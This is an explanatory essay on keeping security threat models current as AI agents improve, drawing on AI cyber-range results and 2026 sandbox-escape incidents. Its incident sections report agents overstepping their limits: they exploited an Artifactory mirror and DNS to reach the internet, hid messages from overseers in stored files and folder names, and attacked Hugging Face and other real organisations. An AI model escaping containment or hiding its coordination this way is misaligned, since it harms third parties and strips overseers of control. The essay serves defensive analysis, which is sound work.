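The time horizon tasks mostly test one skill at a time. To find out whether models can combine these skills, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

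These ranges were easy targets because the model started with network access, the network was undefended, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, a security company. It simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators, and software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had found a route to the target, although AISI had not planted one.

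| Range | Model | Complete solutions | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
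| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and the earlier one could not finish Cooling Tower. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) concludes that organisations may be following the wrong schedule if they update their threat models around major releases. With so few runs, chance could explain some of the improvement, but it still makes sense for an assumption register to record the exact version used for each test.

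Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the important limits of the Zero Energy result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated defences but no security staff to respond to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge, although they still had no login details.

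However, the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC had reviewed Zero Energy's design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary, says the NCSC's experts found no complete route to the target. If so, specialists who read the design carefully missed what the models later found.

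### What "weeks" means

The assumption that an attacker would need weeks can support several decisions, each of which depends on a different measurement. If a firm reads its security logs once a week because it expects attacks to be slow, the relevant measurement is elapsed time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so an attack like that could start and finish between two readings. If the firm assumes that only a well-funded attacker would bother, the relevant measurement is cost, which was $168 for the median run. The time horizon is more useful for an assumption about skill, because it measures how difficult a task would be for a person.

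A more precise assumption is easier to check. "A break-in takes at least two weeks from first access" can be compared with a new test result, while "attacks are difficult" can't. When an assumption depends on task length, a firm can also make a rough estimate of how long it has left:

months left ≈ D × log₂(length of the attack ÷ current time horizon)

If the attack is eight times as long as the current time horizon, three doublings would make it feasible. That would take about 14 months at the February rate or 24 months at the November rate.

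This calculation can help a firm decide which assumptions to check first, but the firm shouldn't wait until the resulting date to check them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI itself had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, and progress was still faster than it predicted.

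### Why the trend is not a failure rate

An assumption about difficulty fails once, when AI models become able to do the thing it rules out. So if models can do tasks 5.9 times as long after a year, assumptions don't necessarily fail 5.9 times as often. Suppose a firm's assumptions rule out attacks of many different lengths, spread evenly so that each doubling in the length of task models can do makes the same number of assumptions false. Steady exponential growth would then produce a steady failure rate. Shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 would multiply that rate by 1.7, and the formula for the review interval would then give about four and a half months instead of six.

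Real assumptions are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Many threat models probably contain some version of "this would take a skilled attacker", and one new model could make all of those statements false in the same week. Other assumptions, such as what a provider's contract says about keeping code, don't depend on task length, and a better model can't change them.

The tests are also a poor guide to how often real attacks will succeed, and their errors run in both directions:

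- AISI limits each time horizon task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It allowed up to 100 million on its ranges and found that models were still improving at that point, so the time horizons understate what a patient attacker could do.
- At a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.
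- Defenders can interrupt an attack. None of these tests shows whether a model could get past a competent security team, and repeated attempts give that team more chances to notice.
- Measured human times cover only a little over a third of the time horizon tasks. The rest rely on experts' guesses.

Finding out what attackers are doing with these models is harder still. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary, says that most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak login details and tricking people, although attackers increasingly use AI to find weaknesses faster. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. For many firms, the assumption most at risk may therefore be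 that nobody will find an old weakness they have decided to tolerate.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to look again at risks they had already accepted. A cut-off date is easy to follow, and the NCSC can't inspect every firm's assumptions. But an analysis from March 2026 would pass this cut-off, even though no model had completed The Last Ones by then. A firm with an assumption register could instead review its entries about what attackers can do, whatever their date.

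### Capability and access

A threat model can go out of date when an agent's capability (what the model can do) or its access (what its operator allows it to reach) changes. If a firm gives an agent a web browser, the threat model's system diagram becomes wrong even if the AI model is no more capable. If the provider upgrades the AI model, the diagram may still be accurate, but a barrier that would have stopped the old model might not stop the new one.

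In Zero Energy, a faulty router gave the models access that AISI had not intended, and the Astra models were able to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it faced the same faulty router, as seems likely, the extra access wasn't enough to help it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test future models from starting points both inside and outside the network. This should make it easier to tell how much of a result comes from the model's access and how much from its ability.

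Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the risk comes from the whole system, including the harness, the tools and how much the model can do without supervision. The consultancy has an interest in selling security work, but its argument fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that most attacks on a model stopped working in a different harness.

Firms also need to be clear about whose model they mean, because an assumption about outside attackers depends on the best model those attackers can use. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes Astra harder to misuse, but attackers may not need it for long. The NCSC cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, are four to six months behind the best ones. It expects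 open models with hacking abilities like Astra's during 2027. The release of such a model should therefore trigger a review of any assumption that attackers can't get one.

Whether an assumption about the firm's own agent holds depends on the model the firm is running. A record set by another company's model may be a useful warning, but the assumption is directly at risk when the firm upgrades its own model.

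### Which part of the threat model each capability reopens

**Longer unattended work** weakens protections that depend on somebody noticing a problem in time. The person who checks the coding agent's changes sees the finished work and may know nothing about the hours of commands that came before it. The firm should find out whether a person or program watches the agent while it works. A spending limit can cut long runs short, but it would have to be quite low, because the fastest successful run on Zero Energy cost about $50.

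**New tools or network access** change the diagram, so the team has to draw the new connection, decide whether it crosses a trust boundary, and reconsider what can go wrong at both ends. AISI gave agents internet access during hacking tests because real attackers would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to take action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

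**Persistent memory** adds another data store, so the team needs to record who can write to it, who can read it and how long the contents last. The first assumption about the coding agent, that only employees write what it reads, now has to hold for everything the agent has saved from earlier tasks. If someone plants an instruction in a file and the agent copies it into memory, deleting the file won't remove the copy. If the memory is on the provider's machines, it may contain code that the provider isn't supposed to keep.

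**Communication between agents** can combine permissions that the firm meant to keep apart. One agent might be able to read sensitive code but not reach the internet, while another can browse the web but not read the code. If they can exchange messages, the code could leak through the second agent. The threat model needs a trust boundary between the two agents and a rule about what may cross it. The firm should also reconsider any decision to have one agent check another's work, since the check relies on the checker being independent.

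**Discovery of unknown vulnerabilities** has the widest effect, because every barrier made of software depends on nobody finding a serious flaw in it. A firm might write that its agent "could not find an unknown flaw", or might assume this without writing it down. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes tests of whether models can find such flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
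|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Still, a firm can no longer safely assume that an agent using either model would never find a new flaw. The zeros in the last row are some reassurance about the best-protected targets, though they cover only two models. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" level of hacking capability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

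A clean scan for known vulnerabilities is weak evidence that a system is safe from an agent that can find unknown ones, and installing updates promptly doesn't fix a flaw that nobody has reported. For each trust boundary, the team should ask what would happen if the software enforcing it failed. If the consequences would be unacceptable, the boundary needs a second barrier or a way to notice the failure quickly.

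### The package mirror

The firm does not monitor the package mirror because it assumes the mirror only serves downloads. The mirror's configuration supports only one of the two claims in that assumption.

| Claim | Type | Suitable evidence | Event that would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mirror's settings allow only downloads | Access | The configuration, plus a trial upload that fails | An upgrade switches on uploads |
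| The agent cannot make the mirror do anything else | Capability | An attack test on a copy of the mirror, using the current model | The provider supplies a model that can find and use a flaw in the mirror |

If the agent found a flaw that let it run its own commands on the mirror, which can reach the internet, it could send the firm's code anywhere, even with every setting correct and the firewall working. Instructions planted by a stranger might lead the agent to try this. It might also try on its own if it couldn't finish a task any other way, since agents at several organisations have done things in tests that their operators never intended.

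The decision not to monitor the mirror was reasonable when the agent had little chance of finding such a flaw. With a model like GPT-6 Astra, the firm should start monitoring the mirror. Normal traffic to a mirror is repetitive, so a program could flag unusual requests without many false alarms. Monitoring wouldn't prevent an attack, and somebody would have to respond quickly, but the firm would no longer be relying on the mirror's software to have no undiscovered flaws.

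The firm could also test a copy of the mirror on a network with no internet connection. Twelve runs at Zero Energy's median price would cost about $2,000, and attacking a single machine should take less work than attacking a whole network. If a public model refuses to take part, the firm could hire specialists with access to a less restricted one. If the model fails to break in, the firm has evidence about that model only. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every run it completed.

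A design change would go out of date more slowly than a test result. The firm could split the mirror between two machines. The first would fetch packages from the internet and pass them to the second, which would serve the agent and have no internet access. An agent that took over the second machine would still have to break into the first to reach the internet. The firm would need to restrict the connection between them as much as possible and add it to the diagram as a new trust boundary.

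## Incident reports: assumptions that were found to be false

A real incident in July 2026 involved a package mirror like the one in the coding agent example. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a sandbox with no direct internet connection. The sandbox did connect to Artifactory, a commercial program that OpenAI ran on its own machines to supply agents with software packages. Agents used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

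Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report includes a dated table of events, so readers can compare what staff knew with what they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits.

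### What OpenAI believed about its sandbox

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The sandbox was therefore the main protection for everybody else.

OpenAI believed that the agents could not reach the internet. Artifactory could reach it because it had to fetch packages, and agents found ways to make it send requests on their behalf. Isolation therefore depended on no agent finding a serious flaw in Artifactory. According to OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. If the sandbox was secure against earlier models, the assumption became false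 as the models improved.

OpenAI also expected agents to use Artifactory only for packages, but the login details it had given them for installing packages also let them store files there. An agent first did so on 20 April, and by mid-May agents were leaving notes there for one another.

The notes also contradicted the belief that agents working on separate tasks would stay separate. Many runs shared one copy of Artifactory and one set of login details. Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory doesn't keep users' activity apart, so an agent could see what others were fetching. The belief had been false since OpenAI set up the service that way, so it was mistaken rather than out of date.

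Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others, so the group learned things that a single agent probably couldn't have. A threat model that considered one agent at a time would not have covered this cooperation.

Another assumption, which may never have been written down, was that an agent with an impossible task would give up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's test results were therefore a reason to ask what a very persistent agent would do when it got stuck.

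The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never built such a check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. The difference matters for a new threat model because locking away the solutions would remove only that motive, and agents might still attack anything that could reveal how the scoring works.

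### Five warnings before the break-in

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response at the time | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent stored a file on Artifactory | None in the report | 82 |
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking others for a missing file | None in the report | 60 |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw message board activity and internet access | 46 |
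| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network | On-call staff investigated and let the test continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Staff found an administrator account that agents had created | Staff rebuilt Artifactory and resumed tests on 7 July | 6 |

The alert of 27 June is the hardest to excuse. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network, but still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The report doesn't give their reasons. Because the agents' task in the test was to hack things, staff may have seen strange network activity as a normal side effect.

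Staff had to judge whether the activity was dangerous enough to interrupt an expensive test. If a pause costs C and an incident would cost L, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents an incident is greater than C/L. If a pause costs $50,000 and an incident $10 million, the threshold is 0.5%, and nobody on call can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.1% chance. With an assumption register, staff could instead have asked whether the agents were still separate, which was easier because they already knew the answer was no.

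An internal team had seen message board activity in May and on-call staff had identified it in June, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not know about the board or understand its importance. If a register had named an owner for each assumption, staff would at least have known whom to contact.

OpenAI accepts that it missed chances to act. Its technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post uses "should have".

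### A repair that left the assumptions in place

Agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The staff who came to restore it found the unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, removed the shared login details from new runs, blocked the routes they knew about and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had built a new message board, with the messages written as folder names.

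The repair removed particular flaws, but OpenAI continued to assume that a program with its own internet connection could safely serve agents that were good at finding flaws. Redoing this part of the threat model would have meant asking what else Artifactory could fetch, store or display.

Rebuilding Artifactory also did not change the model. Part of the model's training had taken place while agents could use the message board and the internet, and OpenAI later concluded that training had reinforced this behaviour. Staff had deleted the notes, but the model still tended to look for ways to leave new ones.

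On 11 July, agents attacked Hugging Face using login details they had found publicly exposed. They eventually ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff began stopping the tests, and on 20 July they linked the attack to their own agents.

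### What changed, and the replay

OpenAI wrote in August that, immediately after the incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet tools, then decided case by case which could resume. It removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and began moving risky code into virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, so that a single flaw shouldn't provide a way out.

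OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries regularly. The technical report explains that checking a security guarantee once isn't enough, because it can fail after several small, seemingly unrelated changes. It advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by what human attackers can pay attention to and coordinate.

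Before the incident, OpenAI had software that checked many agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it did not run on these tests. In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors on. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, the monitors would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI notes that no independent check of this result has been published.

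OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the replay was probably easier to detect than a new incident would be. The 30 hours also seem to start from an escape on the night of 9 July, although OpenAI's table puts the first outside connection after the rebuild almost two days earlier. The replay shows only that an alert would have gone off, and the test continued after a real alert on 27 June.

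### The September incident

On 20 September, OpenAI's new protections faced an unplanned test, according to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish news article that summarises OpenAI's report. During a training run, OpenAI had asked a model to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, a task unrelated to hacking. Most web traffic from the training environment went to an offline store of saved pages, so the model couldn't reach search engines. However, the environment's DNS service, which looks up the numerical addresses behind website names, still returned real answers from outside.

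The model sent questions to an outside chatbot by putting them inside these look-ups. It first asked for the capital of France and got the answer "Paris". It sent 18 more questions, then told the user that it couldn't reliably identify the blogger.

OpenAI had assumed that redirecting web traffic was enough to cut the environment off. In its August report, it had already warned that blocking direct access fails if a shared service offers an indirect way out, and DNS was such a service. OpenAI had drawn the right general lesson from its first review but had not found every place where it applied. It also searched its records and found earlier, similar attempts to get network access, some of which its security systems had not properly detected.

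Detection had improved a great deal. The model received its first outside answer at 09:50, the highest-priority alert followed at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34. In August, OpenAI had said staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. Following that rule would have meant stopping by about 10:35. After the incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it strengthened containment. One case can't show whether post-incident reviews generally improve later performance, but this one suggests checking how quickly staff can stop a run as well as how quickly they notice a problem.

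### Anthropic's open network

A sandbox can also fail because someone misconfigured it. Shostack's *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* links to Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but the network was open. Anadolu Agency reported that three models had broken into three real organisations in tests dating back to April, and that one model's malicious software package had run on 15 systems.

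The assumption that the models could reach only simulated targets was false from the moment Anthropic set up the tests. It would also have been false with a weaker model, though the damage might have been smaller. Trying to open an outside connection before the first test would probably have exposed the mistake in minutes, and outgoing traffic in April could have prompted a review three months earlier. The instructions made matters worse by telling the models that everything was simulated, which gave them less reason to leave a real company's server alone.

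The same connection test might have found no problem in OpenAI's sandbox, because the direct route to the internet was closed. To find the problem, someone had to attack Artifactory with about as much skill as the agents had.

According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* (2026), OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic's admission and a similar one from Meta. If that is right, one company's incident was a useful event trigger for others. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

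### Microsoft's old signing key

Long-standing assumptions also fail in systems without AI agents. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated one such case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft used to prove that a login was genuine, and used it to forge logins and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials.

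Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. Its security depended on Microsoft replacing such keys regularly, and on business and government accounts rejecting a consumer key. Microsoft stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, and it had no automatic warning for old keys that were still in use. Business and government accounts accepted the key because of a mistake in how Microsoft's software checked logins.

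The decision to stop replacing keys would have been an ideal time to review the threat model, because somebody made it deliberately, on a known date, and it contradicted the assumption that no key stayed in use for long. The key was still working two years later, when the attackers used it.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert that its own staff had written, which they investigated even though it had produced false alarms before. Microsoft then cancelled the key, moved its consumer keys to a more secure system and gave more customers access to the kind of logs that had revealed the attack. The Board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable. When the Board published its report, Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key, so at least one false assumption may remain unidentified.

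### Neglect or a new kind of attacker

Security specialists and AI safety researchers tend to draw different lessons from the 2026 incidents. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, cites several specialists who blame ordinary carelessness. Martin Boone thought the Hugging Face incident looked like human error and said that an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams called it a huge failure of control. They commented in July, before OpenAI published its full report, but the shared login details described in that report support their view.

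Others emphasize the agents' capabilities more. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Dor Sarig of Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, takes a middle position, describing every link in the attack as infrastructure that security teams already own but the tireless operator as new.

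If neglect is the main problem, a firm mostly needs a list of known precautions and somebody with time to check them. For example, that person would check whether anything the sandbox connects to can reach the internet, whether separate agents share a login, and where DNS requests go. These checks stay the same when a new model comes out, so a scheduled review should find most of the problems.

If agents are a new kind of attacker, that list will go out of date. The firm then has to repeat its attack tests whenever it gets a much more capable model, including models it never plans to release, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. It also has to reconsider every protection that relies on attackers being few, slow or likely to give up.

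The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that both sides are partly right. It says known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but keeping more capable agents under control will take new research. It also concedes that it was too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

This mixed view fits the evidence best. Agents needed little skill to leave each other notes, and human attackers have smuggled data through DNS for decades. But few threat models would have included hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries and finding several unknown flaws within days.

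The list of precautions takes less work, so a firm should start there. For the coding agent, the list would show that the register has no entry on whether agents working on separate tasks can communicate. The firm could test this in an afternoon by having one agent try to leave a file on the mirror for another to read.

Shostack's explanation is compatible with either view. He cites a news report that OpenAI runs many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the output, and he concludes that they have too much output to judge it well. If he is right, adding triggers won't help unless OpenAI also runs fewer tests or gives people more time to read the results.

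### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often assumptions fail, because organisations mostly choose what to disclose. The blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it has notified dozens of outside parties about its models' activity, while publishing only anonymised summaries. He accuses the company of disclosing incidents too slowly, partly because there are so many to sort through. Incident reports also leave out most successful reviews, because a false assumption caught in time usually causes no incident.

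Companies also have an interest in how they describe their own mistakes. In its first account, in July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, highlighted the August report's less flattering disclosure that an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet in late May. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins said the July announcement was publicity first and an admission of fault second.

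The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a partial check on OpenAI's account. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove information that was not already public. The investigators and OpenAI also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. The only public account of how staff handled the alert of 27 June is therefore OpenAI's own.

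The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers' behaviour too charitably.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. The Microsoft case shows why independence can matter. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the attackers got the key. By November it had told the Review Board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after the Board had asked repeated questions.

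Hindsight can make early signals look clearer than they were. In April, one stray file among the output of thousands of runs would have looked trivial, and nobody could reasonably have predicted a break-in from it. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for the decision on 27 June, because staff correctly identified what the agents were doing at the time. But OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of other alerts they handled that month or the number they were right to dismiss, so it is hard to estimate how disruptive it would have been to stop the tests for every alert that looked equally serious.

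## Studies of post-incident reviews: whether blameless reviews help

Only the OpenAI staff who were on call on 27 June could explain why they let the test continue, and they would need to trust that they wouldn't be fired for answering honestly. Blameless post-incident reviews are meant to create that trust. Supporters claim that these reviews make systems more reliable, but the narrower question for threat models is whether they help a firm find and correct its false assumptions.

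### Where the practice comes from

American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers can send a confidential report of a mistake to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, made the broader argument in books such as *Just Culture*. He treats "human error" as the start of an inquiry rather than its conclusion, because people usually do what seems sensible given what they know and what else they have to do. John Allspaw, who was in charge of technology at the online marketplace Etsy, brought the idea to software in a 2012 blog post for the company. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* describes how the post led one reader to Dekker's books.

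According to a Quartz article, *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, engineers in these reviews described without fear of punishment what they did, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. Of these, a threat model needs the expectations and assumptions. Allspaw's post was mostly about principles, so Etsy (2016) later published a practical guide for people who lead reviews.

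Google spread the practice further through its books on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the first book, warns that incidents may keep recurring if a firm has no formal way to learn from them. A later chapter with the same title says that, in Google's experience, a truly blameless culture leads to more reliable systems. That experience deserves some weight, but it isn't a comparison with similar firms that assign blame.

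*SRE book notes*, a reader's summary of the book's first chapter, stresses that a firm should decide in advance which incidents will need a review. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes holding a review after significant incidents whose outcome surprised people. Surprise is a good trigger for reviewing a threat model because it means somebody expected something else. It can also reveal a false assumption before anyone gets hurt, which a trigger based on the amount of damage can't do.

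The case against blame is that if a firm punishes an engineer whose change caused an outage, other engineers learn to leave out details. Managers then know less about how people do the work, so the conditions behind the outage stay in place. Blame would make practical drift especially hard to find, because the people who know a written rule has lapsed are often those who stopped following it.

### A review of an invented incident

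Suppose someone asks the firm's coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent also edits a settings file, which lets anyone on the internet read the firm's test logs. A reviewer, Priya, approves the change after 40 seconds. Six days later, a customer finds her own email address in the logs.

A firm that wanted someone to blame could finish its inquiry quickly. According to the threat model, a person checks every merge. The firm would conclude that Priya was that person and didn't check properly, send her on a course, and leave the threat model as it was.

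A blameless review starts with a timeline. Someone who wasn't involved in the incident collects the records and asks each person what they saw and believed at each point, before anyone discusses what they should have done. The group then works out which assumption each belief depended on and looks for it in the assumption register.

| Date | What happened | What people believed | Assumption behind the belief | In the register? |
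|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The team let the agent label its own changes, so that reviewers could skim the ones marked "tests only" | Labels would save time for riskier changes | The agent's labels are accurate | No |
| 3 March | Priya approved a change with that label | A change to tests couldn't expose customers | Test logs contain no real customer data | No |
| 4 March | Tom, the engineer on call, closed an alert about newly public files | It was a false alarm, like the previous 12 | Only the marketing team makes files public | No |
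| 9 March | A customer reported the leak | Managers thought someone had read the change | A person checks every merge | Yes, as the fourth entry |

The register listed only one of the four assumptions, and its evidence still looked sound. The repository settings required an approval, and Priya had given one. But an approval was now weaker evidence of a careful review. When the team wrote the threat model, the agent proposed five changes a day and reviewers spent about eight minutes on each. By March it proposed 40 a day, which would have taken more than five hours to review at the old pace. Other reviewers were spending about 50 seconds on changes with the same label, so most of them would probably have approved this one too.

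The team then changes the threat model's fourth entry to "a person reads every change to settings, logins or network access before merging". Only about three changes a day are of this kind, so reviewers have time to read them. The evidence is now the repository settings and a monthly sample of review times. The controller program, rather than the agent, will assign labels based on the list of changed files. The team adds the missing assumptions about labels, test logs and public files, and asks again what could go wrong wherever a decision relied on them.

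Each edit needs an owner and a deadline. The fourth entry's owner was "Engineering", and nobody there had been looking at review times, so a named person now owns it.

A month later, somebody outside the team submits a harmless change to a settings file and gives the change a misleading description. If a reviewer approves it without comment, the repair hasn't worked, even though the register is now up to date. The firm also searches the test logs for customer data and checks that the next alert about public files reaches someone who opens such alerts.

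### What the meta-analyses measured

Researchers have tested reviews of this general kind many times, usually calling them "debriefs" or "after-action reviews". The US Army has used them for decades. In QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), an evidence summary for child welfare agencies, Megan Paul lists the usual questions: what people expected to happen, what did happen, what went well and why, and what they could improve.

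Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, report large benefits from reviews. They measure the effect as d, the difference in average performance with and without reviews, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much performance varies). *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) reports a d of 0.67, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) reports 0.79.

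| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 31 | 61 |
| Participants | 2,136 individuals or teams | 3,499 individuals and 915 teams |
| Outcome | Performance | Several measures of training success |
| Average effect (d) | 0.67, or 0.54 without three outliers | 0.79 |
| Having a facilitator | 0.75 with one and 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Teams did best when they led their own reviews |
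| Video or other records | No clear difference | Objective records helped |
| A fixed structure | Probably helps, but the evidence is thin | Helped in the military, made little difference in healthcare |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their main result, a d of 0.67, as an improvement of about 25%. A d of 0.67 means that the average participant with a review did better than about 75% of those without one, which is 25 percentage points above the middle of that group. The other percentages in the paper fit the same conversion. The 25% figure doesn't mean that people produced 25% more or made 25% fewer mistakes.

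Only six of the 46 samples in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis came from real work, and the rest came from simulations. The effect in real settings was still substantial (d = 0.56), but those samples covered only 348 individuals or teams. Many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random. Staff at ACU, an Australian university, rated the meta-analysis's quality as modest, partly because results varied so much between studies. The effect was larger when people judged performance subjectively (1.07) than when researchers used objective measures (0.58).

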